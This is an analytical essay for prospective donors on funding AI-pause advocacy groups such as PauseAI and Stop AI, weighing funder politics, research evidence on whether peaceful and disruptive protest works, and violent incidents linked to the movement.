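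Elmore has explained Open Philanthropy's refusal in several ways. She cited "political reasons" in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* and has also blamed a distaste for protests. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that the funder gave "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 because it serves Anthropic's interests. These are her interpretations, and the funder's public statements are much more general. In November 2025 a spokesperson said that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks, without mentioning PauseAI US.

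The spokesperson was responding to David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported Sacks's claim that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. Sacks would have had a much better example if Open Philanthropy had been funding the protests. His attack came two years after Elmore's first refusal, so it cannot explain that decision, but it shows what a large funder might have feared.

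This political exposure is a reason for small donors to give. A group funded by many small donations is hard to portray as a billionaire's plot, and its claim to represent ordinary voters is more believable. Someone who works in government relations made a similar point when another AI safety advocacy group was close to dissolving for lack of money. They said that press coverage linking such groups to their funders had made supporting them riskier for prominent donors, and that small donations might help offset that.

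Elmore's accusation about Anthropic is harder to assess. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has funded alignment research at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. That shows a relationship with the industry, but it doesn't establish why Open Philanthropy refused Elmore. Dickens has also suspected Open Philanthropy of avoiding groups that work against AI companies. One of its grantmakers responded by pointing to a recent grant to Palisade Research, another of Dickens's five favourites.

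Doubts about quality should worry a small donor most, because they would apply to a gift of any size. But the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to Elmore's group, so one experienced funder still thought it worth supporting in the year of the break with PauseAI. A commenter on the disendorsement says the Survival and Flourishing Fund has blocked money for all advocacy, including PauseAI. If so, its current refusals are weak evidence about either group's quality. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a small grantmaker reports that many of the best cheap projects get nothing while prestigious ones get huge sums.

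Some funders may refuse because they are short of time. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $300 million, each of them directs an average of $5 million to $10 million. A $300,000 grant that might cause a political row would then take a lot of work for a small share of the money that person directs.

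The law is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. Open Philanthropy has warned applicants to one of its programmes that "law or policy" may limit its awards, but every applicant gets that standard warning. American private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, though they can give general support to charities that do some. Elmore (2023) worried that political advocacy would put her first proposal outside Manifund's scope. By late 2024, Manifund was her fiscal sponsor, which let PauseAI US operate under Manifund's charitable status. She was also setting up a separate 501(c)(4) that could lobby more freely.

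### Other uses of the money

A donor who accepts every argument for the pause groups still has to compare them with the alternatives. ControlAI is the closest rival and works with both American and British politicians. PauseAI says ControlAI's budget is about ten times its own.

PauseAI's leaders see their group and ControlAI as complementary. If they are right, the next donation would do more good at the smaller group. Suppose political influence is the product of what the two spend, and that PauseAI has $300,000 and ControlAI $3 million. Another $50,000 would raise the product by 17% if it went to PauseAI and by less than 2% if it went to ControlAI. But if briefings can win votes without a mass movement, the groups are substitutes, and the donor should choose whichever wins more support per dollar. ControlAI then has an advantage because it has a clear result, the support of British lawmakers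 for its campaign.

PauseAI's team said in June that the group would go back to being run by volunteers if funds ran out, and its Australian chapter expected to carry on. A gift that keeps the paid staff in place therefore adds only what a professional federation can achieve beyond a volunteer one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would suit a donor who wants a halt but dislikes street protest. It develops proposals for governing the most advanced AI and also addresses the public. In 2024, Dickens put it in the top group with PauseAI US, placed PauseAI and ControlAI a step below, and listed Stop AI among the organisations Dickens would not fund. Dickens initially thought MIRI did not work with policymakers, but a MIRI staff member explained that it did and that much of this work was not visible. Donors to MIRI therefore have to take more on trust than donors to a group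 that mainly holds public events.

Technical research appeals to people who expect AI development to continue whatever campaigners do. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* argued that individual researchers who leave the field cannot slow it much, because plenty of others who see no danger will keep going. That is a good argument against relying on boycotts of AI companies, but not against a treaty, which would bind those people too.

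Research also needs small donors less. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, money for the field is growing so fast that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of it for years. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, but here it is describing a weakness in its funder's field. A donor who knows a good researcher might still do well to fund a project that no grantmaker has time to consider, but adding to the budget of a well-known laboratory is harder to justify.

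Finally, donors can try to change who gets elected. Several safety-minded super PACs took part in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that an allied nonprofit, a 501(c)(4), had named only one donor, Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it influence federal elections. At least $5.5 million that the nonprofit passed to the super PACs came from anonymous donors. On the other side, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. That super PAC has backed candidates who oppose strict AI regulation.

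Election money can put a politician's job at risk, which is the incentive PauseAI hopes to create with letters and meetings. But $50,000 is tiny in a contest of this size, and it isn't tax-deductible. The secrecy also makes accusations like Sacks's easier to believe, and a donor who fears that industry will capture the safety movement may not want to join a campaign whose only named institutional backer is an AI company. The midterms are over, so a donation now would go to later races, and a donor can wait to see which candidates make AI an issue before choosing one.

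## Whether protest works and whether radical tactics do harm

Protests tend to be largest where people already support the cause. If a district with big rallies later votes the way the protesters wanted, the rallies may have changed minds, or they may only have reflected what people there already thought. To tell these apart, researchers need something that changes the size of a protest without changing local opinion. Rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics, so rain on protest days provides a natural experiment.

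### Peaceful protest

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) used rain to study the effect of rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held its first big national protest on 15 April 2009. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties. The study compared counties that had similar chances of rain but differed in whether they got at least a tenth of an inch that day. Rain roughly halved the size of a rally. In the 2010 midterm elections, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties, or about 12 extra votes per protester. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies probably worked mainly by getting supporters to the polls.

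Members of Congress whose districts stayed dry for the rallies also cast about one more conservative vote in 2010 than those whose districts had rain, out of 24 votes that a conservative group scored. As a check, the researchers repeated their analysis with rain on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and no date produced as large a combined effect.

Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there and went on organising. Counties where it stayed dry for the 2009 rallies had about 13% more local organisers the next year than rainy ones, and about twice the turnout at the 2010 rallies. That fits PauseAI's view of protest as a way to build a movement. But people who want an AI pause have no major party to vote for, as Tea Party supporters did.

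Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed five natural experiments of this kind and concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US and admitted to hoping for that answer. In the most striking study, places where it rained on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, had more birth defects about ten years later, presumably because smaller demonstrations weakened support for pollution control. Rain on other days had no such effect. Another study linked good weather for the 2017 Women's March to a rise of about 2.5 points in women's share of the vote in 2018. It is less convincing because rain alone did not predict turnout, so the researchers had to construct a more complex weather measure.

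Dickens excluded a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests from the pooled results. In that study, rain a month before the protests began predicted the presidential vote almost as well as rain during them, so something other than the protests may explain the study's result.

Dickens pooled the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results and estimated that peaceful protests gained their side about 1.6 percentage points where the weather was good. Because researchers may not have published studies that found no effect, Dickens then added a hypothetical null result for each real one, which halved the estimate to 0.8 points.

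The main difficulty for a donor is that all of these were large, nationwide American protests for causes that already had wide support. Commons Library's *Disruptive Protest Tactics* cites a study linking the Fridays for Future climate protests in Germany to gains for the Green Party, which suggests that the effect extends beyond the United States, but Fridays for Future was also a mass movement. Tea Party protests drew an average of 815 people per county, more than double the 300 at the London march of February 2026. Even if each London marcher had added 12 votes, the total would be 3,600, or between five and six per British constituency. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens reports finding no good evidence on small protests but suspects they help.

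### Violence, disruption and the radical flank

The evidence against violence is stronger than the evidence about blockades. A study by Wasow, which Dickens also reviewed, compared American counties within 100 miles of a Black-led protest in the 1960s and early 1970s with similar counties farther away. In counties that were 90% white, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.6 points after peaceful protests nearby and fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points after violent ones. Wasow also used rainfall in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, when most of that month's 137 violent protests took place, to estimate the effect of the violence. It lowered the Democrats' share by an estimated 5.6 to 7.9 points in affected counties that were at least 90% white. The Democratic candidate won in three quarters of Wasow's simulations of the 1968 election without those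 protests.

Dickens trusts the rainfall result more than the comparison for peaceful protests, because people may have marched where opinion was already shifting. Neither result is much evidence about blocking a road or an office door, which breaks the law without hurting anyone. For that kind of protest, the answer depends partly on whose support researchers measure.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff measured support for the cause in six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People identified less with a movement after extreme protests (those that were highly disruptive or harmful to others). Stanford Graduate School of Business calls this the "activist's dilemma", because actions that attract attention can also put people off.

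Willer and Feinberg also worked with Brent Simpson on two online experiments about the radical flank effect, with nearly 2,800 participants. These experiments measured support for a moderate group in the same movement as a radical one, either for animal rights or against climate change. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not raise it. This is some evidence against Holly Elmore's hope that demanding a full pause will make milder laws look moderate, though the participants were judging groups, and people may judge laws differently.

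British surveys found something similar outside the laboratory. The research organisation Social Change Lab commissioned three polls before and during a disruptive campaign by the climate group Just Stop Oil in April 2022. Waging Nonviolence (2022) reports that support for the group fell to 18.1%, but support for its climate policies did not fall. That November, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the blockade, and linked greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The study did not randomly assign people to hear about the blockade, so other differences between them could explain part of this link.

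These findings are mostly compatible. Radicals can make themselves unpopular and still help a moderate group, without changing what people think of the policy. The findings conflict on support for the cause itself, which fell in the six experiments but not in the British polls. This may be because most British people already had settled views on climate change. Most people have no settled view on whether AI could cause human extinction, so a blockade might be the first thing they learn about the people who fear it.

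Animal advocacy may therefore be a better comparison than climate. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* finds that animal advocacy protests have mixed results and often harm public attitudes in the short term. Commons Library reports that the backlash after activists disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race, faded within six months. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, from the team that did the Just Stop Oil polling, warns that radical tactics may help moderates most in large movements, where the public can tell the factions apart.

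*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) may be the most realistic test so far. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years, picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers, and showed them to a fairly representative sample of adults. In preliminary results, the effects on environmental attitudes were mixed but mainly positive. The study tests the coverage newspaper readers actually see, but again for a cause they already knew well.

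Dickens has read some of this literature and considers the evidence on disruptive protest ambiguous. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* says Stop AI is morally justified in blockading AI companies but that such protests "don't appear particularly effective".

### Stop AI

Stop AI is the closest thing to a test of radical tactics in AI. It grew out of a "No AGI" (artificial general intelligence) hashtag on social media. Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.

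In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. The group got its widest publicity in November, when a member of its legal defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Stop AI protesters also antagonised people who share their fears. According to Transformer, one took the stage at an effective altruism conference and insulted the speaker and audience, and another shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns about the technology's dangers.

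Later in November, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons, and that it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner disappeared, and Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing. Reichstadter went to jail in early December for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

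Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. By April 2026 it had five co-leaders, who said they were deeply committed to nonviolence and were still protesting at AI companies' San Francisco headquarters. The group deserves credit for warning people about one of its own founders, but a donor would be funding new leaders with a short record. Nobody seems to have polled the public before and after a Stop AI blockade, so there is no direct evidence that the group helps or hurts PauseAI.

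### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier, Goldman reported. According to PauseAI, he posted 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it told him yes, and that he then stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore said the Discord server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising.

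Anyone can join a public server, so his presence on it does not show that PauseAI encouraged him. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced the funding of AI safety groups for David Sacks's argument, sees a less direct responsibility, because she thinks constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said it would be wrong to blame such attacks on the mere existence of protest groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can also push some of them towards violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives people an alternative to violence.

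Both effects could be real. To compare them, we would need to know how many people a group had steered away from violence, and such people rarely make the news. Wasow's results suggest that the attack could hurt the whole cause if the public connects it with peaceful campaigners, and press coverage did put PauseAI and Stop AI side by side. But no poll seems to have measured the effect on public opinion, and nobody has published figures showing a change in donations. PauseAI was short of money two months later, but its dependence on a single large funder could explain that just as well.

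### What the pause groups' protests have achieved

PauseAI held its first protest in 2023 outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. London has consistently had the largest pause protests of any city, so growth is easiest to follow there. As of early 2025, the largest had drawn fewer than 50 people. A march in February 2026 drew about 300, or 500 according to Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms that organised the march with PauseAI UK. Each group supplied roughly half the crowd. If we count only PauseAI's half of the 300, its turnout a little more than tripled in about a year.

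Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, says that turnout always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising, and that a February 2025 protest was small because he was busy. If he is right, paying organisers makes protests bigger, although they are still far smaller than the ones researchers have studied.

The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Independent* and *MIT Technology Review* covered the London march. The clearest political results came from work other than the march. Miller believes that three MPs used PauseAI UK's notes in their speeches at a December 2025 debate, and one of them later tabled the group's proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff attended a screening in Parliament of a documentary about California's AI safety bill.

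PauseAI UK's open letter to Google DeepMind may also have had some effect. The group complained that the company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The timing is encouraging, but Google may have planned to give the institute early access anyway.

PauseAI UK did all of this with very few people. Miller counts about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who will fairly reliably turn up when asked. So the group's record is better evidence that cheap lobbying by a few committed people works than that large crowds do. Letter-writing campaigns also rely on this kind of lobbying.

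### A rough estimate for PauseAI UK

The larger hope is that these crowds will grow. Miller has sketched a future in which protests keep doubling every seven months until an AI disaster, serious but short of extinction, shocks the public. A million people then march in Westminster, and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations on a global pause. A sympathetic commenter put the chance of this at about 0.5%, by multiplying three guesses:

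- **Growth (0.5):** the protests keep doubling at that rate.
- **Warning shot (0.1):** a disaster of the right size happens in time.
- **Government response (0.1):** the government reacts by committing to negotiations.

Miller objected that the last two are not independent, since a government would be much more likely to act after a disaster. He also thought 0.3 was a better guess for the probability of the disaster. He called the probability of a government response fairly high but gave no number, so the 0.5 in the table is only an illustration.

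| Assumptions | Growth | Warning shot | Government response | Chance of the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Growth probably stalls | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Miller's figure for a disaster | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Miller's figure, and a responsive government | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5% |

Even the first row may be too generous. Steady doubling from 300 marchers in February 2026 gives about 10,000 by early 2029 and a million only in late 2032. A disaster in 2029 would have to multiply the crowd a hundredfold almost overnight to reach a million, and none of the three factors accounts for that jump.

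The commenter also pointed out that a donor should ask whether such a march would happen without PauseAI, and how much Britain could do to bring about a treaty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that PauseAI UK accounts for a fifth of the chance of the whole scenario and that a British commitment makes a treaty five percentage points more likely. The commenter's 0.5% then becomes a one in 20,000 chance of causing a treaty. Three years of PauseAI UK's current budget would cost £300,000, or £6 billion per treaty. With the 7.5% in the last row, the price falls to £400 million. Someone who thinks a treaty would substantially reduce the risk of extinction might find either price acceptable, but would still need to consider what ControlAI or a research group could do with the money.

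Miller guesses that PauseAI UK has a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society if its funding and staff stay as they are, and about a 50% chance if it has ten staff. He counts anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at events, as dedicated. If the group has about 100 such volunteers now, it would need nearly seven doublings, which would take about four years at the pace he reports for protests.
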